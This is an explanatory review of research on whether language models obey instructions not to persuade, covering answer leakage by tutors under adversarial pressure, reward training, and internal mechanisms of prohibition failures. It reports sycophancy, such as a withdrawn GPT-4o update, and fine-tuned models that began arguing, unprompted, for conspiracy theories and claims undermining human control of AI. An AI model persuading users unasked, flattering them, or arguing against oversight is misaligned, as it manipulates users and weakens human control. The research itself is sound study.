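These models are several generations old, and current ones may well score higher. The test is also hard for people. In earlier research on sentences with a single biased word, human readers identified the word only 37% of the time. Some of the models' errors must reflect real disagreement about what is neutral. Readers who did not know who wrote each version judged GPT-4's rewrites more neutral than the Wikipedia editors', by 70% to 30%. The model may have applied the policy better than the editors did, as Ashkinaze and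 colleagues thought it had in some cases. Equally, the readers may have mistaken smooth prose for impartiality, so the readers' ratings in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study should be treated with caution as well.

### Tutors that have to withhold the answer

Developers often instruct tutoring software to give hints but not the solution, as in OpenAI's maths tutor example. Like an instruction not to persuade, this requires the model to help users without giving them a conclusion.

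LLM tutors often give the answer when pressed for it. *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (Zhao, Knežević and Käser, 2026) reports an average failure rate of 74% under the most effective kind of pressure, and *Leaks by Installments* (2026) reports rates of 67% and 75% for two small models. An older study cited by Zhao and colleagues found that ChatGPT disclosed solutions in 66% of tutoring interactions in 2023. The recent figures come from deliberate attempts to extract the answer, mostly from small or medium-sized open models, so they are weak evidence of how often a leading model would fail with a cooperative student.

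Pisan (2026), in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*, describes a tutoring system for two university programming courses and argues that a prompt is necessary but not sufficient. When a single prompt must make the tutor warm, accurate, inclined to ask questions and unwilling to reveal the solution, these aims interfere with each other. Pisan added separate checks on the tutor's replies, and the system then met all four of its targets, including that at least 95% of replies under pressure should stay within the permitted level of help. The tests used scripted students and an automated auditor, so real students may still find gaps.

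Whether a tutor fails also depends on how failure is defined. Zhao and colleagues counted a failure when the tutor disclosed the final answer. *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (2026) also counts giving a decisive calculation, or hints so narrow that the learner no longer works out the key step, so a tutor could pass the first test and fail the second. Even so, a tutor's replies are easier to check than an answer about politics, because a maths problem comes with an answer key.

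### Do users' opinions move less?

Most of this evidence concerns the text models write, or what readers think of it. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured participants' opinions and used an instruction very close to a directive not to persuade. The 336 American participants rated their preference for defence spending from 1 (substantially decrease) to 8 (substantially increase), talked to one of three chatbots, then rated it again. The neutral chatbot's prompt included the sentence "Avoid persuading the user toward one side." The other two chatbots were told to argue, one for a smaller budget and one for a larger budget.

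Support for defence spending rose by an average of 0.18 points among people who talked to the chatbot that argued for an increase. It fell by 0.44 points with the chatbot that argued for a cut, and by 0.25 points with the neutral one. These averages suggest that the neutral chatbot was less neutral than its prompt told it to be. The fall with the neutral chatbot did not differ significantly from the fall with the chatbot that argued for a cut, though it also did not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance.

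But the averages may be unreliable. According to the paper's breakdown by political group, 24 users of the neutral chatbot raised their rating, 17 lowered it and 81 kept it the same. For the average to fall by 0.25 points, those 17 people would have had to drop by an average of more than three points. Drops that large would have spread the answers more widely than the paper reports, so at least one of the figures seems to be wrong. If the counts are right, the neutral chatbot's users changed their ratings less often than people who talked to the two chatbots told to argue. About two thirds of the neutral chatbot's users kept their rating, compared with slightly under half of the others.

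*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) found a similar pattern in a smaller group of 83 people. After a discussion with a balanced chatbot, 31% changed their opinion, compared with 59% for a chatbot that always disagreed and 33% for one that reinforced their existing views. If the directive is read most strictly, to mean that nobody's view may change, the balanced chatbot failed with almost a third of its users. But the study had no control group to show how many would have changed their minds anyway.

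Neither experiment included the same chatbot without its neutral instruction. To measure the instruction's effect, researchers would need to randomly assign people to use one model with or without it, then compare their views afterwards. A further group with no conversation on the topic, like the one in the feminism study, would show how much the model influences people without the instruction. No published experiment seems to have done this, which is the main gap in the evidence. Nobody can therefore say how much telling a model not to persuade reduces its effect on users. *DeliberationBench* does not fill this gap, because it compares people who discussed policy with a chatbot to people who chatted about travel.

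An experiment on instructions not to persuade is still missing, but *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested the opposite instruction. After four weeks of getting used to a chatbot platform, 3,160 people used it for another eight weeks. Some had an unmodified chatbot, while others had one secretly instructed to argue against their position on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The secret instruction shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. One openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much, because basic income rarely came up naturally in the other conversations. An instruction not to persuade would presumably also make little difference in a general-purpose chatbot, and more in a service that people visit to ask about a ballot measure.

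Education researchers have run an equivalent of the missing experiment. Pisan summarises a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which roughly a thousand secondary-school students practised with an ordinary chatbot, with a version of the same model that guided them without giving answers, or with neither. The ordinary chatbot raised scores during practice but lowered them in a later exam taken without it. The version that withheld answers kept the improvement in practice and removed the later loss. Restricting what a model tells users can therefore change its effect on them, and a randomised trial can detect that change.

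A trial testing whether an instruction reduces persuasion would have to be large. GPT-4o's default influence was about 0.14 standard deviations in the studies of feminism and history. If an instruction removed all of that influence, researchers would need about 800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard test, or about 3,200 if it removed half. Adjusting for people's starting opinions would reduce these numbers, but an experiment the size of Wise and colleagues' could easily fail to detect the effect of an instruction that worked.

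## How are models trained to follow instructions and to hold back their views?

Whether a model can stay neutral on request depends partly on post-training, where developers choose which replies to reward. They reward replies that follow instructions, but can also end up rewarding replies that argue well.

### Examples, ratings and rewards

After pre-training, a model can continue any text, including a partisan leaflet. Given a question about rent control, it might produce an answer, more questions or an angry rant, because all of these follow such questions somewhere on the internet. Developers narrow this down with supervised fine-tuning. People or other models write example conversations, and training adjusts the model so that each example reply becomes more probable. If c is the context and t₁ to tₙ are the tokens of the example reply, training reduces

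loss = −log P(t₁ | c) − log P(t₂ | c, t₁) − … − log P(tₙ | c, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

A model learns to follow instructions from example replies that obey an instruction in the context. Examples that pair "take no side" with an even-handed reply would directly teach it how to follow an instruction not to persuade. But the loss counts every token of the reply, so the model also learns the writers' habits. If the writers usually end with a recommendation, the model learns to do that too.

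Good examples are slow to write, and most people find it easier to say which of two replies is better. In preference training, raters compare pairs of replies, and the developer fits a reward model, which gives each reply a score r that predicts the raters' choices. The usual formula goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

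The function σ is called the logistic function. If two replies have equal rewards, raters should choose each half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, they should choose A about 73% of the time.

The formula doesn't account for why raters prefer a reply. Suppose they compare a balanced reply about rent control with a one-sided one, and pick the one-sided reply 60% of the time because they find it more convincing. To match that rate, the reward model has to score the one-sided reply higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The reward model then rewards persuasion even though nobody asked for it.

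The developer next trains the language model to earn higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. If β is the weight of the penalty, the ideal result of this training is

P_new(reply | c) ∝ P_old(reply | c) × e^(r(reply)/β)

If the model originally gave the one-sided reply 5% of the time and the balanced one 95%, training with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the one-sided reply by about 58, so the model now gives it 75% of the time. With β = 1, it gives that reply only 7% of the time. Real training involves far more than two possible replies and rarely reaches the ideal, but a mild preference among raters can clearly become a strong tendency in a model.

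Whether a pool of raters favours one-sided replies probably depends on its political mix. In the study by Stray and colleagues, conservatives and liberals each gave slightly higher approval to GPT-5.4's answers for their own side than to its balanced answers. A pool drawn from one side would reward arguing for that side. But if a pool weighted both groups equally, balanced answers would average about 0.69 on the study's approval scale and either kind of one-sided answer 0.61, so that pool would reward balance.

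A mixed pool of raters helps less when people rate the answers to their own questions, as users do with ChatGPT's thumbs-up button. Each user can then reward agreement with their own side, and a model that can infer a user's politics from the conversation can learn to agree with them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, and said that a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the problem. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' published rules, cites the update as an example of a model's behavior departing from those rules.

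Developers can also reward persuasion on purpose. Chang and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which post-training substantially raised the rate at which models changed users' political opinions. The study shows that training can make a model more persuasive, but not how much ordinary preference training does so by accident.

In the third kind of post-training, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, a program rather than a rater scores the model's replies. The model writes several replies to the same prompt, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare the answer with the correct one or run the code.

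### Why a word limit is easier to train

The same method can teach a model to follow instructions if there is a way to score how well it follows them. In *Replay Failures as Successes*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) divide the requirements in an instruction into hard constraints, such as length or format, which a program can check, and soft constraints, such as style, which require judgement. In their training, a reply scores 1 for each requirement it meets and 0 for each it misses. Fixed rules score the hard constraints, and an LLM judge scores the soft ones.

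A limit of 150 words is a hard constraint. If the model writes six replies and two are within the limit, any program that counts words will pick out those two, whatever the topic. After enough rounds of training, the model writes shorter replies.

"Do not argue for a conclusion" is a soft constraint that applies to the whole text. The rent-control reply used a grandmother to present the supporters' case and a rate of return to present the opponents'. Neither sentence would break the rule alone, but the contrast between them slanted the reply. A single score for the reply therefore provides little information during training about which words to change.

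The judge may also get the score wrong. A judge trained on much the same text as the model may share its slant and so fail to detect it. The older models that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested were often wrong about which Wikipedia edits were biased. Newer judges are probably better, but a judge's errors matter more in training than in testing, because training makes the model more likely to produce whatever the judge scores highly. If the judge scores slanted replies too highly when they contain words such as "balance" and "complex", the model will learn to use those words and keep the slant.

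Most real instructions combine several requirements. Suppose an operator asks for an explanation of rent control in under 150 words, in plain English, that does not argue for a conclusion. If replies are scored by the share of requirements they meet, a fair 160-word summary in plain English gets two out of three, and so does a 140-word polemic in plain English. Zhang and colleagues warn that such averages can lead a model to neglect some of its instructions. Trainers can instead reward only replies that meet every requirement. The model then has to avoid arguing for a conclusion to earn any reward, but a weak model may never meet every requirement, which would leave it with no rewarded replies to learn from.

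Zhang and colleagues reuse failed replies. Their method deletes the parts of the instruction that the reply didn't follow, then trains the model on the shortened instruction, with the reply as a success. The polemic becomes a correct answer to a request for a short, plain explanation. It still counts as a failure under the original instruction, so the model can learn that the same text is acceptable without the directive and unacceptable with it. This is useful to operators because few would want a model that could never argue a case.

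The researchers report that small models trained this way match leading ones on tests of instruction following. For soft constraints, though, the method works only if the judge detects that the polemic argues for a side. They also used DeepSeek-V3.1 as the judge in both training and evaluation. High scores on soft constraints could therefore mean either that the small models learned the requirement or that they learned what DeepSeek-V3.1 accepts.

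### Habits that resist instructions

Even a clear instruction may conflict with a habit from training. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and several Chinese universities, tests whether models can follow instructions that conflict with such habits. The team had helped prepare data for supervised fine-tuning and noticed that annotators aim to write correct, tidy and readable answers. The researchers reversed these standards to create eight types of unusual instruction. Some ask for advice without bullet points, lists or paragraph breaks, and others ask for code without comments or for deliberately wrong answers. The benchmark has 1,012 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, and LLM judges score the replies.

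On the English half, 22 models scored between 30% and 76%. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, while GPT-5 scored 74% and Claude Opus 4 scored 67%. Models that reason before they answer generally did better than versions that don't.

| Model | Unusual formatting | Code without comments | Deliberately wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73% | 84% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 47% | 80% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45% | 83% | 31% |
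| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22% | 85% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% | 72% | 0% |

The differences between types of instruction are more informative than the overall scores. Qwen3-235B-Instruct, a large Alibaba model, almost always left out comments when told to but usually failed to change its formatting, even though both instructions go against what good examples normally contain. Habits from training can therefore differ in strength, and an operator can't tell how strong one is without testing.

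The researchers attribute the failures to "cognitive inertia" from fine-tuning. This is plausible, but they did not compare each model with a version trained on different examples, and some of the questions may be hard for other reasons. In one category, for example, the prompts are several times longer than average and the instruction changes partway through. The researchers also concede that the instructions, which they compare to IQ test puzzles, may have little practical use. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably do better.

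None of the benchmark's eight types is an instruction not to persuade, so its results apply to such instructions only by analogy. An instruction not to persuade probably conflicts with a model's habits more on some topics than on others. Developers already train their models to be even-handed about elections and abortion, so an operator who asks for this reinforces that training. But when a user asks which of two laptops to buy, a helpful example reply in the fine-tuning data usually picks one, so an operator who forbids this is asking for something that fine-tuning has mostly discouraged.

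### What happens when training teaches a model to argue

Chang and colleagues tested whether changes to a model could make it persuade people without being asked to. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another Alibaba model. It has about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is very small by current standards.

Chang and colleagues adapted an existing benchmark of 600 claims and removed its persuasion instructions, which told the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. For each claim, a simulated user says they don't believe it, and an LLM judge decides whether the model's reply tries to persuade them that it is true.

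Before any changes, the model's first reply tried to persuade the user of 91% of the harmless factual claims. Most people would want this, because those users were doubting something true. The rate was 78% for controversial claims, such as that abortion should be illegal in all circumstances, and 59% for harmless opinions, such as that freshly squeezed juice tastes better than bottled. It fell to 25% for claims that would undermine human control of AI and 23% for conspiracy theories. It was zero for claims almost everyone would consider harmful, such as that you should kidnap somebody's relative.

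The 78% figure is hard to reconcile with the researchers' observation that the unmodified model usually gave balanced replies. The judge may have counted some balanced replies as persuasion. The user in this test has already given one side, so a model that adds the other supplies arguments for the claim. In the abortion example, the user opposes a total ban, and the model acknowledges that view before mentioning people who worry about abuses. A strict judge could easily count this as breaking a rule against one-sided argument, though that is debatable.

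#### Steering the model's activations

Chang and colleagues first tried activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour while it runs without changing its parameters. A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents the text as a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can find a direction, or vector, for a trait by subtracting the activations when a model doesn't show the trait from those when it does. Adding the vector to the activations pushes the model towards the trait.

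They extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up), and added each at layer 15, 20 or 25. The model took on the expected personality, but it did not reliably try to persuade more often. The clearest increase was with the hallucination vector, which raised the rate of persuasion attempts on conspiracy theories from 24% to 28%. For controversial claims, harmless opinions and claims about undermining control, most rates fell slightly.

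The team also built a vector for persuasion itself from 36 pairs of replies in the benchmark, with one reply in each pair trying to persuade and the other not. Coming from the test material should have given this vector an unfair advantage, but it did no better. Steering every layer at once slightly raised the rates for factual claims and conspiracy theories and lowered some of the other rates.

This null result may reflect having too few pairs (thirty-six) to find a good vector, or steering too weakly. It still counts against the idea that persuasion in this model can be easily turned up or down with a single vector. The researchers only tried to increase persuasion, so the study doesn't show whether subtracting a vector would help a model obey an instruction not to persuade.

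#### Fine-tuning on honest arguments

Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. When Chang and colleagues trained the model on examples of an evil persona, its persuasion attempts rose from 23% to 70% for conspiracy theories and from 0% to 82% for the plainly harmful claims. They fell from 91% to 6% for harmless facts, which suggests that the model had begun arguing for falsehoods.

Developers are probably much more likely to train a model to sell than to be evil, so the team ran a second experiment with 1,294 arguments about 56 fairly uncontroversial claims. They removed the 280 arguments that used deception and fine-tuned the original model on the rest, which were all truthful arguments on harmless topics. Again, they did not prompt it to persuade anyone.

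| Type of claim | Persuasion attempts before | After training on honest arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Controversial | 78% | 77% |
| Harmless opinion | 59% | 72% |
| Undermining control of AI | 25% | 33% |
| Conspiracy theory | 23% | 59% |
| Plainly harmful | 0% | 4% |

The rate for harmless facts rose as well. In the published examples, the original model called the juice sceptic's view "a thoughtful perspective" and mentioned the merits of both drinks. The fine-tuned model called the taste of fresh juice "simply unparalleled" and, in another reply, called a user's opposition to kidnapping "deeply troubling". No training example contained anything like this. The model seems to have learned a general habit of taking a position and arguing for it, which extended to positions that no developer would choose.

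If the 600 claims are split evenly, with 100 per category, the error in each comparison is roughly six or seven percentage points. The 36-point rise for conspiracy theories is far too large to be chance, but chance could just barely explain the 13-point rise for opinions. The rises for undermining control and for the plainly harmful claims are small. Each fine-tuned model comes from a single training run, and a larger model with more safety training might respond differently.

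The scoring also counts persuasion in only one direction, a weakness the researchers acknowledge. A model that tried hard to convince people that abortion should never be illegal would score zero on the claim that it should always be illegal. The fine-tuned model sometimes argued for a claim and sometimes against it, so the flat result for controversial claims may hide an increase in persuasion. The same flaw probably explains why evil training appeared to reduce persuasion on those topics.

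Operators who reuse a model fine-tuned for another purpose cannot assume that it is as even-handed as the model it came from. For example, a company might train a sales assistant on honest product pitches and later use it to answer questions about company pensions. Chang and colleagues did not test whether instructing the fine-tuned model not to persuade would have restored the old behaviour.

### What the developers want from their models

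Developers write rules for the behaviour they want post-training to produce, and these rules determine what an instruction not to persuade adds to a model's defaults.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly have to use judgement in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company dropped most of its detailed style guidance but kept objectivity as one of its stronger defaults. A request for a particular perspective must be explicit, and the model should not infer one from what it thinks people would like to hear.

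The requirement for an explicit request matters because users can override many of OpenAI's weaker defaults with only a hint. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed it to swear, but a user whose earlier messages suggest left-wing views has not asked for left-wing answers. If training gets a model to follow this distinction, it prevents ratings from teaching the model to give each user their own side.

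OpenAI describes the model's proper role as that of an adviser. In February 2025, it compared the model to a high-integrity human assistant who helps people make their own best decisions. Under the 2026 text, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, if a user is about to send an angry email that they may regret, the model can point this out and help them reflect. It should not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made".

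A strict directive not to persuade would restrict even this. "You may regret sending that" gives a reason against sending the email and none for it, so a judge could reasonably call it an argument. Under the same text, models should follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its wording, so the operator's reason for giving it would matter a great deal. An operator who wants neutrality about politics presumably wouldn't mind a word of caution about an email. Mowshowitz also reports a new rule against getting around a prohibition through indirect action. Read broadly, that rule would cover a model that withholds its opinion but arranges the facts to convey it.

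Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. This is a problem for soft constraints, because a model or a judge learns where the limit is from borderline examples.

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 sets a similar default by comparing Claude to judges, mediators and civil servants, who serve people with opposing politics and are expected to say little about their own views. On contested questions, Claude should offer balanced information, use neutral words rather than loaded ones, and generally not volunteer an opinion on the most divisive issues. If asked for its view, it may politely decline to give it. Operators can adjust these defaults.

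The constitution also says Claude should respect people's own reasoning, and it suggests a test for manipulation: if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. The test should catch a deliberate trick. It would be less effective against a slant like the one in GPT-4o's history summaries, because a model can't apply the test to a slant it hasn't detected.

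Mowshowitz sees a widening contrast between the two documents, with OpenAI relying on rules of action and Anthropic on character. The difference matters little to an operator who wants no persuasion, because both companies already ask their models for balance on contested political questions and let operators ask for more. An instruction not to persuade adds most where the defaults allow a model to argue, either because the user requests it or because the question is an ordinary one on which people expect advice.

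### When the model should still speak up

Both companies want their models to be direct about plain facts. Anthropic wants Claude to hold back its views only on questions where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, it wants Claude to say so and avoid false balance, even if the answer is unwelcome. In OpenAI's flat-Earth example, the model also stated the facts before it stopped pressing the point. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

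Correcting a user can mean arguing for a conclusion. If a user writes that they will stop taking insulin because cinnamon cures diabetes, giving equal space to both views would be dangerous, but even replying only "that is false, please don't stop" is arguing for a side. Anthropic explicitly says that Claude should give basic safety information or point to emergency services when someone's life is at risk, whatever the operator has said.

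OpenAI's equivalent promise, in its 2025 rules, is to give people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information in ChatGPT and its other consumer products. OpenAI encourages companies that build on its models to do the same. This commitment doesn't require them to, though OpenAI's usage policies still apply. Mowshowitz found these principles unchanged in the 2026 edition. An operator who tells a model not to persuade would therefore do well to state the exception for danger in the prompt.

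In March 2026, OpenAI also described a pledge not to use system messages (hidden instructions to the model) to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. It noted that such commitments go beyond behaviour that anyone can measure directly. A user who reads a slanted answer cannot tell whether it came from training, a hidden instruction or chance.

### How often models follow the written rules

OpenAI has published figures on how well its models follow its rules as a whole. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested six models on 596 short conversations covering 225 points in the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a reply counted as compliant if its median score was 6 or 7.

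| Model | Compliant replies |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

GPT-4o, whose default influence showed up in the studies of feminism and history, did worst. Guo and Wolfe point out that the rules have changed since OpenAI trained its older models, which explains part of the gap between older and newer models, but they also see real improvement. The newest models scored about the same. With 596 conversations, the difference between 84% and 87% could be due to chance.

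These figures provide little evidence about persuasion. The post gives no separate result for objectivity or steering, and with fewer than three conversations for each point in the rules, such a result would be based on only a few replies. Guo and Wolfe describe their coverage as low-resolution and warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores don't reflect how important each rule is or how often it comes up. The conversations are also everyday ones in which users don't push for a forbidden answer, so models probably fail more often under pressure.

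Another reason for caution is that GPT-5 Thinking graded its own replies and scored highest, which could be a fair result or a preference for its own way of writing. Guo and Wolfe checked the grading guidelines against human labels of sample replies, which should have caught crude errors. They also gave the grader a short guideline for each conversation, which helps most when the requirement is simple. In their published example, a developer has set up "HaikuBot" to answer only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three, so the grader only has to count the haiku. If the developer had instead told HaikuBot not to take sides on rent control, the grader would have had to judge whether the haiku favored a side.

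## Why is it harder for a model to avoid something than to do something?

A prohibition isn't always harder to follow than a request. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 recent models short writing tasks with rules that a program could check. When there was only one rule, the models complied 98% of the time, whether the rule was to include certain words or to leave one out. As the number of rules rose to 12, compliance with the prohibition fell less. Over the whole experiment, the models left out the banned word in 90% of cases and included the required words in 80%.

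But when the only rule was to avoid a particular letter, models complied just 47% of the time. A short essay can do without almost any single word, whereas a common letter turns up in nearly every sentence. Some of the failures are technicalities. Across the experiment, more than a fifth came from models that used the letter while refusing the task or restating the rule. Even so, the contrast suggests that a prohibition is hard to follow when the model would otherwise use the forbidden thing often.

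### How a model scores the next token

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention copies information between positions in the text, so an earlier "do not" can affect the processing at the position where the answer begins. The feed-forward network processes each position separately and seems to add much of what the model learned in training about which words belong together.

After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, then

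P(token i) = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + e^(z₃) + …)

Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 2.7.

An instruction such as "do not say Paris" works only if the model's layers turn it into a lower logit for "Paris". The more probable the token was to begin with, the further its logit has to fall. If "Paris" starts with a probability of 94%, its logit has to fall by about 5.7, relative to the other tokens, to bring the probability down to 5%. If it starts at 10%, a fall of about 0.75 is enough.

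### Semantic pressure

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured how often such instructions fail in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the small model that Chang and colleagues fine-tuned to argue. The experiment used 2,500 prompts with one obvious answer each, such as "The capital of France is ___" or "Spill the ___", and required the model to answer in one word. Rana then added an instruction not to use the obvious word and collected 16 answers to each prompt, or 40,000 in total.

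Rana's term for the pull of the obvious word is semantic pressure, which is the probability of the forbidden word when nothing is forbidden. If c is the prompt without the prohibition, and v stands for each way of writing the word (with or without a capital, for example), then

pressure = sum over all v of P(v | c) × P(the word ends there | c, v)

The second factor stops "Parisian" from counting as "Paris".

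The forbidden word appeared more often when the pressure was higher. The curve that Rana fitted to the data is

P(violation) = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × pressure)

where σ is the same logistic function that reward models use. At a pressure of 0.1, the sum in brackets is about −2.67, which gives a 6% chance of a violation. At 0.9 it is about −0.47, which gives 39%.

| Semantic pressure | Prompts | Answers that used the forbidden word |
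|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 22% |
| 0.8 or more | 903 | 44% |

The curve fits these averages well but predicts individual prompts much less accurately, since prompts with the same pressure had very different violation rates.

The instruction still helped a lot at high pressure. Without it, a word with a pressure of 0.9 would appear about 90% of the time, so the prohibition prevented more than half of those uses. At low pressure it had almost no net effect, because two opposite effects roughly canceled. In the 942 prompts below 0.2 where the model's most likely answer complied, the instruction lowered the word's probability by an average of only 0.02, since the word was already unlikely. In the other 62, it raised the probability by 0.41.

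Rana's test is unusually hard to pass because obeying the instruction often means giving a wrong answer. For example, a model that has to name the capital of France in one word without writing "Paris" has no good reply. Some violations may therefore come from training to give correct answers rather than from any special difficulty with prohibitions. By contrast, a model that an operator has told not to persuade users still has plenty of good replies.

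The party game Taboo is a fairer test in this respect. A player describes a word so that others can guess it, without using five closely related words printed on the card. In *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026), two open models played it in Italian with 194 cards. When the prompt didn't list the forbidden words, only 25% to 34% of the descriptions happened to avoid them all, so the models usually used at least one. When the prompt did list them, 91% of the descriptions by Gemma 3 4B complied. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reached 97% when it reasoned before answering and 72% when it did not. Evidently, even small models can usually avoid words they would otherwise be likely to use, if there is another way to do the task.

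### Where compliance and failure part

Rana also looked inside the network to find out why the same instruction works on some prompts and fails on others. For this analysis, the model always picked the most probable token, and a prompt counted as a failure if the model used the forbidden word. There were 624 failures and 1,876 successes.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Researchers can apply the model's final scoring step after any layer to see roughly what the model would answer if it stopped there. The forbidden word had almost no probability in any group of prompts until layer 22. Without the prohibition, its probability rose in nearly the same way for prompts of equal pressure, whether or not the model later avoided the word when told to. With the prohibition, the probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell when the model avoided the word, but kept rising when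 it failed.

Rana then split each logit into the amounts that attention and the feed-forward networks had added. In layer 27, on high-pressure prompts with the prohibition, the feed-forward network raised the forbidden word's logit by 12.4 in failures and 9.7 in successes. Attention lowered it by 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. Both differences made the logit higher in failures, but the feed-forward difference was about seven times larger.

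The forbidden word, such as "Paris", got more attention than "Do not" in 90% of the failures and 93% of the successes, so attention to the forbidden word does not distinguish failures from successes. The paper's first version sorted failures into types without checking how often successes showed the same signs. Rana has since corrected this, along with several errors in the code, and rerun all the experiments.

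To test whether the late layers cause the difference, Rana copied activations from the run without the prohibition into the run with it, one layer at a time. When the model had successfully avoided the forbidden word, copying the last layers raised the word's probability by up to 0.38. When the model had failed to avoid it, copying late layers lowered the probability by up to 0.15, which implies that the prohibition had made the word more likely.

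That second result probably overstates how often prohibitions backfire. The copying experiment used equal numbers of failures from each range of pressure. In the full data, 438 of the 624 failures had a pressure of 0.8 or more, where the prohibition usually helps a little. Most of the 624 were cases of weak suppression. The instruction lowered the word's probability by more than 0.1 in 40% of them, though not enough to prevent the failure, and changed it little in another third. It raised the probability in the remaining 27%.

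These results come from one small model and one-word answers. Rana acknowledges that part of the gap between successes and failures follows from defining a failure as a case in which the forbidden word stayed probable.

### The white bear

In 1987, the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues reported that telling people not to think of a white bear can make them think of it more. Wegner later proposed that people have to keep checking for a thought to avoid it, and that checking brings it back. Two papers test for the same effect in language models but measure different things.

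*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tests when naming a forbidden concept makes it more likely to appear. The researchers gave nine open models prompts such as "Write about animals on a farm. Do not mention sheep," added up to 1,024 tokens of other text, and then measured the probability of the forbidden word. The probability was generally highest soon after the prohibition. Text on the same topic, such as a sentence about cows and pigs, kept it higher than unrelated text did, and text that repeated earlier content had the weakest effect. In one model, GPT-OSS-20B, the prohibition raised the word's probability little or not at all.

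This is weak evidence that the prohibition itself backfires. The paper's main measure compares the word's probability with its probability after the longest texts, and the prohibition is in the prompt both times. "Sheep" may be likely simply because it has just appeared, and it would be likely after a sentence about cows and pigs even without the prohibition. Rana's comparison of the same question with and without the prohibition is a better test. There, the prohibition raised the word's probability in about one in six prompts, counting both successes and failures.

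The two studies also found the effect in different parts of the network. Mann and colleagues disabled attention heads, the separate units that make up attention, one at a time in Llama 3 8B. They found that 15 to 20 heads, mostly in the middle layers, accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. Rana found the difference in the last layers, mainly in the feed-forward networks. Both descriptions could be right, because the studies used different models and methods. Disabling a head also removes whatever it passes on to later layers, while Rana's method counts only direct effects on the logit.

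Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, examined whether a model still represents a concept internally when it obeys an instruction not to mention it. For example, they had Llama 3.1 8B write about an arctic environment. One prompt asked it to include a white bear, another told it not to mention one, and a third made no reference to bears. They then used probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's activations whether a concept is present.

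The probes' scores were highest when the prompt asked for the concept, somewhat lower when it forbade the concept, and far lower when the concept was absent. Ramnauth and Scassellati found the same order in Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, where they tested prohibitions that described the concept without naming it. They did not generally find a white bear effect in the full psychological sense, in which the forbidden concept would score higher than the requested one.

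A concept is unsurprisingly easier to detect when the prompt has just mentioned or described it. A model also needs some record of what is forbidden to avoid it, so the trace may be part of how the model complies. The trace would be more worrying if it affected the reply. Among replies that avoided the forbidden words, those written under a prohibition were slightly closer in meaning to the concept than those written without any reference to it, by 0.012 on the paper's measure of similarity. When told not to mention self-harm, for instance, the models often turned to crisis management and safety planning. The paper's introduction lists "avoid political persuasion" among the instructions that might have this effect, but its experiments only forbade mentioning topics.

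*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar experiment that Anthropic ran on its Claude models in 2025. Researchers told a model to write out a given sentence and, while writing, either to think or not to think about an unrelated subject, such as aquariums. They measured how closely the model's activations matched the pattern they had found for that subject. The match was stronger when the model was told to think about the subject, but in most models it was still above the level for random other words when the model was told not to.

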